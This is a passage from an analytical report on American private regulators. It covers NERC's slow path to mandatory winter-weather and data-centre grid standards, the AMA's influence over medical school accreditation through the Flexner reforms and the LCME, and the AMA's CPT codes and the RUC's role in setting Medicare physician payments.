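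The next major storm hit before that date. On 23 and 24 December 2022, utilities in the Southeast, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, cut off about 5,400 megawatts of customer demand at the worst point, the largest deliberate cut in the history of the eastern grid. Some 90,500 megawatts of generation had failed unexpectedly. More than eleven years after the 2011 report, NERC still had no mandatory standard in force for preparing generators for winter.

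### Where the years went

The first enforceable requirement came in April 2023, eleven years and eight months after the investigators' report of August 2011. By then, Texas generators had had more than 33 years of warning, counting from the 1989 freeze.

| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 to June 2013 | 22 | NERC considered a standard and its drafting team recommended rejection |
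| June 2013 to July 2019 | 73 | Companies had voluntary guidance |
| July 2019 to June 2021 | 23 | NERC developed and filed a mandatory standard |
| June to August 2021 | 2 | FERC reviewed and approved it |
| August 2021 to April 2023 | 20 | Companies had time to prepare |

The decision to rely on guidance caused more than half of the delay. FERC's approval, the step that makes NERC seem slow compared with a body such as FINRA, took two months. A fast track for minor rules would have made almost no difference, because FERC had no rule to review for most of the period.

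NERC's committees made the 2013 decision with the industry's support. FERC shares responsibility for the six years that followed, because it saw the 2014 failures and had the power to order a standard. Even after February 2021, NERC's Standards Committee delayed approving another cold weather request "despite a plea" from a NERC vice president, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Standards Committee Delays Action on Cold Weather SAR*.

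Texas could have acted on its own, since there was no federal winter standard for a state rule to contradict. After 2011, the Texas regulator asked for more detail in companies' emergency plans but did not require them to protect their plants from freezing. The Flaw's *The Blind Eye Blizzard*, which presents the episode as regulatory capture, reports that ERCOT resisted part of the effort to collect weather information. Within months of the 2021 disaster, the state legislature ordered winter preparation, and the regulator adopted a first set of rules that October, almost a year and a half before NERC's took effect.

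NERC also has no authority over gas wells, processing plants or pipelines. It can require a power station to insulate its pipes but not a gas company to keep supplying fuel. Its standard EOP-011-4, which FERC approved in February 2024, requires grid operators to identify critical gas facilities and avoid cutting their power during an emergency. After the 2022 storm, FERC and NERC investigators called for new reliability rules for gas infrastructure, which only Congress and the states can make.

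### From a plan on paper to a plant that runs

A company could satisfy the 2021 standard by writing a plan and training its staff, even if its plant was still likely to freeze. The next standard, EOP-012, covers the equipment itself. It requires each owner to calculate an "Extreme Cold Weather Temperature" for its site, the temperature that the site has fallen below in only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000. The owner then has to show that its units can run at that temperature, or fix them. FERC required NERC to change the first two versions of the standard. It did not require changes to the third, but it still has questions about it.

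NERC filed EOP-012-1 in October 2022. FERC approved it on 16 February 2023 but told NERC in the same order to rewrite it. DAA's *FERC Issues Order on Cold Weather Reliability Standards* lists its faults as undefined terms, broad exceptions and exemptions, and long compliance periods. Some companies thought the standard was already too strict. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Rehearing of Cold Weather Standard* (2023), they objected that FERC had not considered the cost, and in April FERC denied their request for a rehearing.

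Cost probably explains much of the resistance. A plant owner pays for insulation every year but needs it perhaps once in ten years, and most of the harm from a blackout falls on other people. The market does reward plants that keep running. In February 2011, a working Texas plant could sell power at the maximum price of $3,000 per megawatt-hour. By 2021 the maximum had risen to $9,000, but nearly half the needed capacity still failed.

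FERC had set a deadline of 16 February 2024 for the rewrite, but the industry voted the new draft down in late 2023. Ken DeFontes, the chair of NERC's board, publicly warned that if the Standards Committee did not allow a quick second vote, or if that vote failed, the board would "have no other choice" but to use its special power to act without the industry's approval (Utility Dive, 2023). The committee allowed the vote, and the industry approved the draft, apparently because of the threat. The board adopted EOP-012-2 in the week of the deadline.

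This time the ISO/RTO Council, which represents the regional grid operators, asked FERC to send the standard back because it was too vague, RTO Insider reported. Grid operators have to cut customers off when generators fail, so they have good reason to want strict rules for generators. FERC largely shared their concern. It approved the standard in June 2024, before the first version had taken effect, but gave NERC nine months to make five changes.

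Most of them concerned one exemption. An owner could declare a "Generator Cold Weather Constraint", meaning that some circumstance prevented it from protecting a unit against freezing. The definition referred to "reasonable cost" and "good business practices", which left owners much room to excuse themselves. FERC wanted NERC to clarify the definition, check every declaration and review it more often. It also wanted shorter repair deadlines, which owners could extend only with NERC's consent.

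The industry rejected two drafts of EOP-012-3 in the last three months of 2024. According to NERC, the board used its special power in January 2025, and NERC staff, drafting team members and Standards Committee representatives prepared the text. NERC filed the standard on 10 April 2025. FERC approved it on 18 September and brought its start date forward to 1 October so that it would apply before winter.

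EOP-012-3 removed the references to cost from the definition, but two of the listed grounds for an exemption still involve cost. An owner may claim an exemption if protecting a unit would force it to retire early without an acceptable replacement, or would lead the owner to cancel a new plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wanted FERC to delete both grounds, arguing that inspectors could not judge them objectively, and the grid operators also called them subjective. FERC kept both. Inspectors, usually from the regional entities, must now confirm each claim, and owners must review theirs at least every three years.

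The deadlines are long as well. An owner has 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to add new protection, so an owner who adopted a plan in October 2025 may have until October 2029 to finish. Units that start operating in October 2027 or later must comply from their first day or qualify for an exemption.

### Whether the mandatory rules have helped

The record since 2023 is encouraging. Arctic storms crossed much of the country in January 2024 and January 2025, and grid operators got through both without the deliberate power cuts of 2021 and 2022. In late January 2026 an ice storm left about a million customers in the South without power, mostly because ice brought down local lines. NERC has no authority over those lines, so the outages are weak evidence about its standards.

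It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to NERC. Texas has had its own winter rules since 2021, enforced by a state regulator, so a Texas plant that kept running in 2025 was obeying two sets of requirements. ERCOT has also gained a lot of battery storage. Operators everywhere had two recent disasters to learn from and might have prepared more carefully even without any rule. The storms also differed in temperature, wind and duration.

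Eight days after rolling blackouts began in Texas in 2011, cold weather returned and ERCOT's winter demand reached a new record, yet nobody lost power. FERC and NERC attributed this to the cold being milder and shorter, the wind being weaker, and many of the emergency repairs still being in place. They could not say how much each had contributed, even with detailed records from the companies involved.

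Official measures of NERC's performance are inconclusive. In its annual *State of Reliability* review, NERC reported that conventional generators were unavailable about 8.5% of the time in 2022, the worst figure since it began collecting the data in 2013. That figure provides a baseline from before the winter rules took effect, but an annual average combines outages caused by frozen pipes with those caused by worn-out turbines, and it reveals little about the few days that matter most. FERC reviews NERC every five years, but it starts from NERC's self-assessment and mainly checks whether NERC still meets the conditions of its certificate.

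FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) said the commission needed more data to determine whether the standard dealt with its concerns about exemptions and the temperature formula. It ordered NERC to report every two years for a limited period. Those reports should at least show how many plants have claimed exemptions. A better test of the standard would compare failure rates in the same storm for similar plants with and without the required protection.

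The evidence is clearer that the earlier, voluntary approach was not enough. Texas companies received advice after 1989, and NERC issued a guideline in 2013, but further large failures from the same causes followed each time. Some companies surely followed the advice and kept their plants running, but too many did not.

### Attempts to move faster

NERC has known for some time that its procedures are slow. In 2022, a group of industry representatives proposed that each project have one drafting team instead of the two NERC had often used, one to refine the request and another to write the standard. The group also suggested shortening repeat comment periods and dropping the final ballot, which only confirms an earlier result. A task force took up a broader redesign in 2025, which led to the October 2026 ballot on retiring the Standards Committee. The history of the winter standards gives some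 support for retiring it, since the first request ended at the committee in 2013 and the committee delayed another in 2021. But the committee also granted the waiver that rescued EOP-012-2, and whoever takes over its powers will face the same pressure from companies that dislike a proposal.

Large data centres are the first big test of whether NERC can move sooner. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Virginia led dozens of them to switch to backup power at once, cutting demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts. The grid coped, but *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports NERC's warning that a similar incident among larger sites could start a chain of shutdowns. Training an AI model creates a second problem, because a large site's demand can fall by 300 megawatts within moments when one phase ends, then jump back when the next begins.

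NERC again began with advice. It issued an alert in September 2025 recommending precautions to utilities, and in November it published a draft guideline that drew more than 800 comments, according to NERC (2026). Previously it had waited years to see whether its advice worked, but this time it held a technical conference in February 2026 and started work on mandatory standards the following month.

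NERC also issued a second, more urgent alert in May. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that companies had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. An alert is much quicker to issue than a standard because it needs no ballot. But with an alert, NERC can require only a reply, and only from organisations on its register. It therefore sent the May alert to the utilities that serve data centres, and the data centres themselves did not have to reply.

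The proposed rules became narrower between April and October. In April, NERC suggested registering sites that draw 20 megawatts or more and connect at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The standards that passed in October start at 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. The higher thresholds spare smaller operators the expense, but a cluster of sites below them could still disconnect from the grid at the same time.

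Even so, NERC acted much faster on data centres than on winter preparation. It filed its data centre standards in November 2026, about 28 months after the Virginia incident. For winter preparation, it took 124 months to get from the February 2011 storm to the June 2021 filing.

Part of the explanation may be who had to pay. Generating companies were voting on expensive winter-preparation duties for their own plants, whereas most of the voters on data centres were utilities and grid operators deciding what a different industry should do. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, urged NERC to hold data centres to requirements similar to those for generators. The Data Center Coalition would not say whether it supported mandatory standards, and asked NERC to base any requirements on complete evidence and on what the equipment can do. NERC's speed on data centres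 is therefore weak evidence that it would move as fast to regulate its own established members.

Other bodies have acted on ride-through, which NERC's first standards postponed. The Texas regulator voted unanimously on 9 July 2026 for rules meant to keep data centres connected and prevent cascading blackouts (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, filed its own proposal with FERC on 16 November. PJM (2026) says the disconnection in Virginia that July was the largest of its kind in the operator's history.

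In early December 2026, NERC's and PJM's proposals were both awaiting decisions at FERC. The commission took two to five months to approve each of the main winter standards. At that rate, it would rule on NERC's filing between January and April 2027. Data centres would then have to comply by the deadlines in the approved schedule.

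## Medical school accreditation and the American Medical Association

Whereas NERC got its powers from a single statute, the AMA gained its influence over the training of doctors gradually, as state governments came to rely on its judgement of medical schools. The AMA is a membership association, founded in 1847, and most American doctors do not belong to it. It cannot license doctors or stop them from practising. State medical boards do both. They are public bodies, and doctors usually hold most of the seats. A doctor whom the AMA expels can go on treating patients, but one who loses a state licence cannot. (The AMA also owns the codes that doctors use for billing, which give it a separate kind of influence.)

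### How a private grade acquired legal force

Around 1900, many American medical schools were small businesses. The professors lived on students' fees, so they lost money whenever they turned away a weak applicant. States had begun to license doctors again, and in 1889 the Supreme Court upheld a West Virginia law that offered a licence to graduates of "reputable" medical colleges. Boards applying such laws had to decide which colleges were reputable, but few boards could afford to inspect the country's 160 or so schools.

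The AMA inspected the schools for them. It set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904, and by 1907 the council had graded the schools. It approved 82 and judged 46 deficient but capable of improvement and 32 beyond repair. The council did not publish the grades, because professional etiquette discouraged doctors from attacking one another in public. It turned instead to the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, which hired Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical training. Flexner visited 155 schools in the United States and Canada, many of them with the council's secretary.

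The Flexner Report, published in 1910, named each school and described its laboratories, finances and entry requirements. Flexner found schools that admitted students without a high school education and others with almost no equipment. He recommended keeping 31 of the schools.

Neither the council nor Flexner could close a school, but state boards could ruin one by refusing to license its graduates, and they increasingly did so based on the AMA's grades. The Federation of State Medical Boards, formed in 1912, accepted those grades as authoritative. A school with a low grade soon had little to offer its students, even though no legislature had decided that the AMA should regulate medical education.

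### The chain today

The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), founded in 1942, took over the council's role in judging schools. The AMA and the schools' own association, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), sponsor the committee, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Executive order takes aim at diversity requirements for medical school accreditation*. The committee accredits MD programmes. Accreditation is a formal finding by a recognised body that an institution meets its standards. A different body accredits schools of osteopathic medicine, whose graduates are also fully licensed physicians.

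The committee writes its standards and invites comments on them. A school under review fills in a long questionnaire and writes a study of its own weaknesses, while its students run a separate survey. A team of visitors, mostly from other medical schools, inspects the school and reports to the committee, which makes the decision. Established schools normally undergo this review every eight years.

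A new medical school must pass several stages of accreditation, and it cannot enrol students until it passes the first. The medical college at the University of Houston admitted its first students in 2020 and had graduated three classes by the time it gained full accreditation in 2026. According to the University of Houston (2026), the accreditation lasts five years, the longest period open to a new school.

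Under federal regulation, the Secretary of Education recognises accreditors that the U.S. Department of Education considers "reliable authorities" on the quality of education. Department staff review an accreditor's application, an advisory committee holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. Recognition lasts up to five years. Recognition of a university's accreditor lets the university qualify for federal student loans and grants. Most medical schools belong to a university that has this access through another accreditor, so the LCME's recognition matters more for federal programmes that support medical training and for state laws that refer to it.

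State licensing laws generally require graduates of American MD programmes to have a degree from an LCME-accredited school, pass the national licensing examination and complete at least a year of supervised hospital training. Foreign graduates, who make up roughly a quarter of practising doctors, have a separate route. The LCME therefore controls the main domestic route into the profession, but not every route.

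Medical school deans, professors and practising doctors fill most of the committee's seats, with places for students and members of the public. The two sponsors have traditionally paid most of its costs and supplied its senior staff, while schools pay the considerable costs of preparing for a review. This funding is secure, but it comes from the profession and the schools under inspection, and no agency approves the LCME's budget as FERC approves NERC's.

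A school that loses its accreditation can appeal within the LCME, go to arbitration and then sue, though courts usually defer to accreditors on academic questions. The Department of Education cannot reverse the decision or edit a standard. Its main sanction is to limit, suspend or end the LCME's recognition, which affects the accreditor as a whole, whereas FERC can reject a single standard. If the LCME lost recognition, a state whose law named the committee could continue to accept its accreditation, but a state whose law required a federally recognised accreditor would have no accredited MD programmes until it changed the law or another body took over.

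### What happened after the closures

The United States had 162 medical schools in 1906, 131 in 1910, 95 in 1915 and 81 in 1922. The number of new graduates fell from about 5,700 in 1904 to about 2,500 in 1922. The supply of doctors fell more slowly, because those already in practice kept their licences. Paul Starr's history *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* reports 173 doctors per 100,000 people in 1900 and 125 in 1930.

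Thirty-one schools had disappeared before Flexner published his report, although he often gets the credit or the blame for all of these changes. States were already demanding longer courses and better laboratories, which a small school could not pay for out of fees, and the AMA had already graded the schools. Flexner probably hastened the closures, and he helped steer the philanthropic money that rebuilt the surviving schools, but nobody can neatly separate his influence from these other causes.

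It is harder to tell whether patients gained, because having fewer doctors might reduce care while better training might make it safer. The economists Karen Clay, Grant Miller, Margarita Portnykh and Ethan Schmick compared places that were more and less exposed to the closures. They found that the closures reduced the supply of doctors, yet mortality fell, including among infants. This finding is the best evidence for the reformers' case, and it is plausible, since a badly trained doctor in 1910 could easily do more harm than good. However, cities were cleaning up their water and milk in the same decades, and comparing places removes that influence only if the improvements were unrelated to the pattern of closures.

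The closures disproportionately affected Black students. Flexner visited seven Black medical schools and recommended keeping two, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville. The other five had closed by the early 1920s. Most southern schools refused Black applicants, so a Black student whose local school closed often had no alternative nearby. Flexner wanted Black doctors to concentrate on hygiene in Black communities, partly to protect white people from infection.

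In 2020 Kendall Campbell and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Network Open* that the five schools might have produced between about 27,800 and 35,300 additional graduates by 2019 had they stayed open, depending on how fast they grew. The true loss could be smaller, because the estimate assumes that poor schools would have found the money to meet rising requirements, and because some of those students may have trained elsewhere. Even a fraction of that loss would be large, because Black doctors are still scarce.

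### Quality control and restricted supply

Defenders of the reforms point to the conditions Flexner saw, in which patients could not tell a competent doctor from a dangerous one and schools that depended on fees had little reason to fail anyone. The AMA had the expertise to judge schools, and the boards that used its grades were public bodies that were free to ignore them.

Milton Friedman made the opposing case in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), arguing that a profession can limit entry by deciding which schools to accredit. Limiting medical school places is less visible than failing candidates in an examination, because people who never get in do not protest as doctors. As an example, he cited the Depression, when the AMA's council told medical schools they were admitting more students than they could train properly. By his account, every school cut its intake within a couple of years.

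The two readings are compatible, because a reform can raise both quality and doctors' incomes, and the people who run it may not know which of the two motivates them. Flexner himself wanted fewer and better doctors. He thought that America had too many, with four or five times as many per head as older countries such as Germany. No outside body was obliged to ask whether a cheaper or less restrictive standard would have protected patients equally well. State boards consisted largely of doctors, and the federal government did not begin recognising accreditors until the 1950s. Nobody had a duty to weigh the loss of doctors in rural areas or of medical schools open to Black students.

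### The executive order of April 2025

Federal recognition was meant to ensure that accreditors were competent, but on 23 April 2025 President Trump used it to press them on a contested political question. His executive order, *Reforming Accreditation To Strengthen Higher Education* (Federal Register, 2025), accused accreditors of forcing schools to discriminate in the name of diversity. It named the LCME, the American Bar Association's council for law schools, and the body that accredits hospital training for new doctors. It objected to an LCME requirement that schools recruit students so as to achieve "mission-appropriate diversity outcomes". The order directed the Secretary of Education to assess whether to suspend or end the LCME's recognition, and the Attorney General to help investigate medical schools.

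The administration's legal argument relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision against race-conscious university admissions. An agency that recognises accreditors has good reason to object if one of them requires schools to break the law. But the teachers' union AFT pointed out that the order gave no example of a school that had lost accreditation, or even been sanctioned, under the diversity standards.

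On 19 May, 26 days after the order, the LCME voted to drop its diversity criteria. According to Campus Reform's *Medical school accreditor halts DEI program evaluations*, which relays a report in USA Today, the committee was responding to new state and federal measures and wanted one set of expectations for all schools. That explanation is credible, since some states had already restricted diversity programmes and a school there might have been unable to satisfy both the state and the LCME. The timing still suggests that the order strongly influenced the vote.

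The Center Square's *National medical school accreditor drops remaining DEI requirements* reports that the committee later went further and, in its standards for 2027–28, dropped the requirement that schools teach students about biases in themselves, in others and in the delivery of health care. That requirement concerned what students learn, whereas the order had criticized the LCME over recruitment.

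Concessions did not necessarily end the pressure. The law school council had already suspended its diversity standard when Trump signed the order, but department staff still recommended denying it recognition in August 2026, according to Blake (2026), in *Accreditor Panel Tables Vote on ABA Recognition*. The advisory committee debated the case for seven hours in September and postponed its vote. Moody (2026), in *Accreditation Panel Recommends Suspending APA, Punts on ABA*, reports that the committee then deadlocked, but recommended suspending the accreditor for psychology over alleged failures to address antisemitism. The department could also challenge admissions it believed to be unlawful without going through an accreditor. In July it opened investigations into the admissions practices of five medical schools, as described in Reuters' *US Education Department probes five medical schools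 over admissions practices* (2026).

### New rules for accreditors

The order also led the department to rewrite the recognition rules. A committee of negotiators from higher education agreed on a text in May 2026. The representatives of students and veterans abstained, according to ACE's *The U.S. Department of Education's Proposal on Accreditation* (2026), a summary by the main association of American universities. The department published a draft in August and the final rule, with "no substantive changes", on 29 October, according to Spitalniak's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (2026). The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027.

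Part of the rule addresses the complaint that professions control their own accreditors. *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), the U.S. Department of Education's August draft, bars an accreditor from sharing staff, equipment or computer systems with an affiliated professional association. The accreditor must set its budget without consulting the association and may not ask for the association's views on standards. The two also may not have offices in the same building, though the accreditor gets an extra year, until July 2028, to move out. The department argued that such close ties can lead to inflated qualifications and limits on entry to a profession.

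The LCME has close ties of this kind. Its name is a registered trademark of its two sponsors, and its list of changes to its standards, LCME (2026), gives an AAMC contact address. The law firm Faegre Drinker expected the rule to make most accreditors of professional programmes fully separate from affiliated associations. How much the LCME must change is less certain, because the Higher Education Act exempts some accreditors from its separation requirement if schools use their accreditation to enter federal programmes other than student aid. However, the rule adds its own conflict-of-interest controls.

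Another provision addresses the problem that Friedman described. An accreditor must have "clear and convincing evidence" that the public needs protection before it restricts access to a profession, for example by raising the cost or length of training in a way that may benefit an affiliated association. It must also show that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no less restrictive measure would work. The AMA's council never had to pass such a test. The test might have forced the council to consider the effects on Black students and rural patients, but it might also have kept bad schools open for years, since the mortality evidence that now supports closing them did not exist in 1910.

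The rule also makes it easier to start a rival accreditor. A new body no longer needs two years of experience before it applies, though it must accredit at least one institution or programme before it can be recognised. The U.S. Department of Education has also awarded nearly $15 million to support new accreditors and institutions seeking or changing accreditation. Competition would weaken the LCME's monopoly, but Ogus's warning about competing regulators applies, because a weak school would look for a lenient accreditor. The department acknowledged that risk in 2019, when it last loosened the rules, and later found that few institutions had switched. A rival to the LCME would also have to persuade the state boards to accept graduates of the schools it accredits.

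The rule also requires accreditors to examine whether a college protects academic freedom and promotes "intellectual diversity", and bars them from enforcing diversity requirements that the administration considers illegal. *Trump's Accreditation Overhaul Finalized* (Blake, 2026) reports concerns that this makes oversight political. The Higher Education Act bars the Secretary from adding criteria for accreditors that the Act does not require, so opponents can argue in court that the Secretary has exceeded that limit. If the rule survives, a later administration could use the same power to impose opposite requirements.

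Since 1 July 2025, Canada's medical schools have been accredited only by a Canadian committee, and no longer by the LCME. The country's medical association and its association of medical faculties welcomed the change, citing recent events in the United States (AFMC, 2025). The Canadian Press reports that the decision dates from 2021, so the order did not cause the split. An American state that wanted to stop relying on the LCME would have to build its own committee, whereas Canada already had one, set up in 1979, with its own standards and experience.

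The LCME is rewriting its standards for 2028–29. Its *Call for Public Comment on Proposed Changes* (2026) invited responses between July and September and said the aim was to make the requirements clearer and simpler in a "dramatically altered" environment for medical education.

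## How the American Medical Association's codes and valuations enter Medicare payment

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, relies on two products from the American Medical Association (AMA). One is a list of codes that identify what a doctor did, and the other is a set of recommendations on how much work each service takes, which affects what the doctor earns. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cannot edit the codes. It can change any of the recommendations, but it adopts about nine in ten.

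### The code list

The AMA created Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) in the 1960s. Each service has a five-character code. For example, 99213 is a fairly simple office visit by a patient the practice already knows. An insurer's computer can read the code, look up a price and pay the claim without anyone reading the patient's notes.

A panel of 21 people decides which codes go on the list. National specialty societies appoint 12 of them, according to the AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel*, and insurers' associations and health professions other than medicine also have seats. The panel answers to the AMA's board, is independent of any government agency and has sole authority over the list's content.

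Any interested party, such as a specialty society, doctor, hospital or insurer, can apply for a new code. As McKnight's explains, AMA staff first check whether the application raises a new issue, and if it does, they send it to advisers, most of them nominated by specialty societies. The panel then votes. For a permanent code, it expects evidence that the service works and that practitioners across the country already perform it. Newer techniques can get a temporary code. A new edition of the code set takes effect each 1 January. Manufacturers follow the process closely because hospitals have trouble billing for treatments without a code.

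Medicare adopted the codes in 1983. In 1996 Congress told the health department to choose national standards for electronic claims, and the department chose CPT for doctors' services. Insurers and providers that exchange claims electronically had to comply by October 2003 and give up the local codes that many had invented.

The regulation adopts CPT as the AMA maintains it, so a new code becomes mandatory without the government approval that each NERC standard needs. CMS still decides whether Medicare will pay for a service that has a code, and it can create its own codes, known as G-codes.

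### What the codes earn

The AMA owns the copyright in its billing codes and charges for licences. Its royalties rose from $65.8 million in 2011 to $284.8 million in 2023, according to figures from the news site STAT repeated in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Admin Putting Major Medical Association's Billing Code 'Monopoly' Under The Microscope* (2026). Royalties made up about 58% of the AMA's total 2023 revenue of $495.1 million, though some of them may come from licences for other products.

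The AMA earns far more from royalties than from members' dues. *AMA's Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC)*, from the American Council on Science and Health, gives older figures of about $72 million a year from the AMA's coding and valuation property and about $38 million from dues. If dues are still near $38 million, royalties now bring in more than seven times as much.

This income is as dependable as NERC's compulsory levy, because anyone who bills electronically needs the codes. But no agency reviews the AMA's prices or how it spends the proceeds. The AMA is also the largest lobbying group for doctors, and doctors who refuse to join because of its politics still help fund it through the price of billing software.

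### How the committee values a service

Since 1992 Medicare has paid doctors according to the resources each service uses. A Harvard team led by the economist William Hsiao worked out the original scale, but it needed revising as medicine changed. The AMA and the specialty societies formed the Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC) in 1991 and offered its advice to the government.

The committee has 32 members, and major specialty societies appoint 22 of them, according to the AMA's *Composition of the RVS Update Committee (RUC)*. Four seats, including one for primary care, rotate every two years.

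When a code is new or due for review, the societies whose members perform the service survey those members. Respondents read a description of a typical patient and estimate how long they spend before, during and after the service. They also judge how demanding the work is, compare it with a service that already has a value, and suggest a value for the service under review. For services performed fewer than 100,000 times a year, at least 30 physicians must respond, according to the AMA's *Introduction to the RUC*. More common services require more responses. The societies present their results to the committee and take questions from its members. A recommendation needs a two-thirds vote to go to CMS.

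The doctors who supply the estimates also receive the payments. The main safeguard within the committee is that other specialties have a reason to object. Medicare's rules require changes in relative values to be roughly budget-neutral, so a large increase for one service lowers the payment for everything else. A cardiologist therefore has a reason to challenge an inflated claim from an orthopaedic surgeon. But the cardiologist's society will need votes when its own codes come up, which gives the cardiologist a reason to be lenient.

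CMS publishes proposed values in the summer, takes comments and issues a final rule in the autumn. It can accept, reject or partly change the committee's recommendations. The committee has described itself as doctors "exercising its First Amendment Right to petition the federal government". Its recommendations are therefore legally advice, and a doctor who objects to the final values has to complain to CMS.

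### From relative values to dollars

Each service has three sets of relative value units: for the doctor's work, for practice expenses such as staff and rent, and for malpractice insurance. Medicare multiplies each by a local cost adjuster, adds them up, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor:

Payment = [(work × local adjuster) + (practice expense × local adjuster) + (malpractice × local adjuster)] × conversion factor

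The conversion factor in 2026 is $33.40 for most doctors and $33.57 for those in certain payment schemes that hold them responsible for cost and quality. Suppose a service has 2.00 units for work, 1.50 for practice expense and 0.20 for malpractice, in a place where all three adjusters equal 1. The total is 3.70 units, so at $33.40 per unit the fee is $123.58.

The table shows how the payment for this invented service responds to various changes.

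| Case | Total units | Conversion factor | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 payment | 3.70 | $33.40 | $123.58 |
| Work valued at 2.20 instead of 2.00 | 3.90 | $33.40 | $130.26 |
| Work cut by 2.5%, to 1.95 | 3.65 | $33.40 | $121.91 |
| Original units at the 2027 factor | 3.70 | $32.63 | $120.73 |

The higher work value adds $6.68 to each payment, or $668,000 a year for a service that doctors perform 100,000 times. Calsyn and Twomey (2018) point out in *Rethinking the RUC* that Medicaid and private insurers also use Medicare's relative values, so an error affects payments well beyond Medicare.

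The RUC mainly affects how Medicare's payments are divided among doctors. It has much less influence over the conversion factor, because Congress sets the annual updates. The 2027 figure comes from *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026). Most of the drop is due to the expiry of a one-year 2.5% increase that Congress granted for 2026, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026).

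### How accurate the values are

In 2014 Congress ordered the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to examine the RUC's work. Medicare then spent about $70 billion a year on some 7,000 kinds of physicians' services. GAO's *Medicare Physician Payment Rates* (2015) found that the RUC reviewed values regularly, but that its recommendations might be inaccurate because of weaknesses in its process and data.

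The surveys were the clearest weakness. The Incidental Economist's *Wreck the RUC* quotes the GAO's figures for the 2015 payment year: the median survey had 52 responses, and the median response rate was 2.2%. Of 231 surveys, 23 had fewer than 30 respondents. The small samples would matter less if they were representative, but the doctors who reply may differ from the rest, and they know that their answers may affect their own fees.

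The GAO also found that CMS accepted most of the committee's recommendations. According to AMA's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025), CMS accepted 91% of them for 2026, including all of those for a new family of 46 codes for restoring blood flow in the legs. For 2027 it proposed to accept 88%, according to AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule* (2026). The AMA credits the 2026 figure to the persuasiveness of practising clinicians. But the acceptance rate is weak evidence of the recommendations' quality, because an agency with no figures of its own would probably accept most of them even if they were mediocre.

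Measured times are a better test. In a 2016 pilot study for CMS, Stephen Zuckerman and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation, collected times from a few health systems and found that the fee schedule allowed more time than doctors took for most of the services they examined. In a 2019 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, David Chan, Johnny Huynh and David Studdert compared the committee's estimates for 293 common operations with times from a national surgical registry. The average gap was about a fifth of the committee's estimate, with some estimates too long and others too short. Using the measured times would have reduced payments to orthopaedic surgeons and urologists and raised them for heart surgeons and neurosurgeons.

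The surgical study does not support the idea that surgeons systematically exaggerate how long they operate, but errors of that size are large for a system meant to rank services accurately against each other.

Another dispute concerns care after an operation. Medicare's fee for many procedures includes follow-up visits during the next 10 or 90 days. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) says that several years of data show these visits are not occurring, although Medicare still pays for them. The AMA calls the data collection flawed. CMS had required some doctors to report each visit with a code that brings no payment, which gives a busy practice little reason to record it carefully. In July 2026 CMS proposed pausing the collection, citing the burden on doctors, but also asked whether to extend the requirement to all of them.

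### Specialists and primary care

Critics have long said that the system favours doctors who perform procedures over those who mainly talk to patients and examine them. Surgeons often get faster as they gain experience and their equipment improves, whereas a conversation about diabetes takes about as long as it did in 1992. If nobody lowers the values for the faster procedures, their fees become too high, and because of budget neutrality, part of the excess comes out of family doctors' fees. CMS has said that relying on the RUC tends to benefit specialists more than primary care, according to I.M. Matters' *Calling balls and strikes on reimbursement pitches* (2025).

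Hsiao, whose research led to the system, later criticized it. Public Citizen's *Inside Job* (2014) quotes him as saying the work had become "a political process, not a scientific process" once the AMA took it over.

The committee has replied that 16 of the 28 voting members it had at the time came from specialties that earn most of their Medicare income from office visits and similar services. This answers the charge that surgeons can outvote everyone else, but it is a weaker answer on primary care, because the 16 include specialists who mainly do consultations.

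The AMA also defends the method, telling Becker's that academic researchers helped develop the survey protocols (*How CMS' proposal challenges AMA's role in setting pay rates*). The committee's chair, Ezequiel Silva, told the journalist Christopher Cheney that its minutes are public and that a new body without its clinical expertise could harm payment and care. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine urged CMS to use more data and consult more experts. *New report mischaracterizes process for determining Medicare physician reimbursement, RUC says*, in Medical Economics, reports that the committee welcomed this suggestion but asked for corrections to the National Academies' report.

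Silva's point about expertise is strong. Someone has to explain why a difficult airway takes longer to manage than an easy one, and few civil servants can. But the government could consult doctors about what an operation involves without asking their medical societies to run the survey used to price it.

### The efficiency adjustment of 2026

In its final rule of 31 October 2025, CMS went beyond correcting values one at a time and cut the work units of most services by 2.5% from January 2026. It also cut the time that the fee schedule assumes for the central part of each service by the same percentage. CMS reasoned that doctors become faster with practice and better technology, and that the RUC's surveys fail to capture the change. HealthLeaders' *Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Includes One-Time 2.5% Payment Increase* quotes CMS's view that many time assumptions are "overinflated".

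The agency arrived at 2.5% by adding up five years of the productivity figures in the Medicare Economic Index, a measure of inflation in the cost of running a practice. It did not measure how much faster doctors had become. It plans to repeat the calculation every three years.

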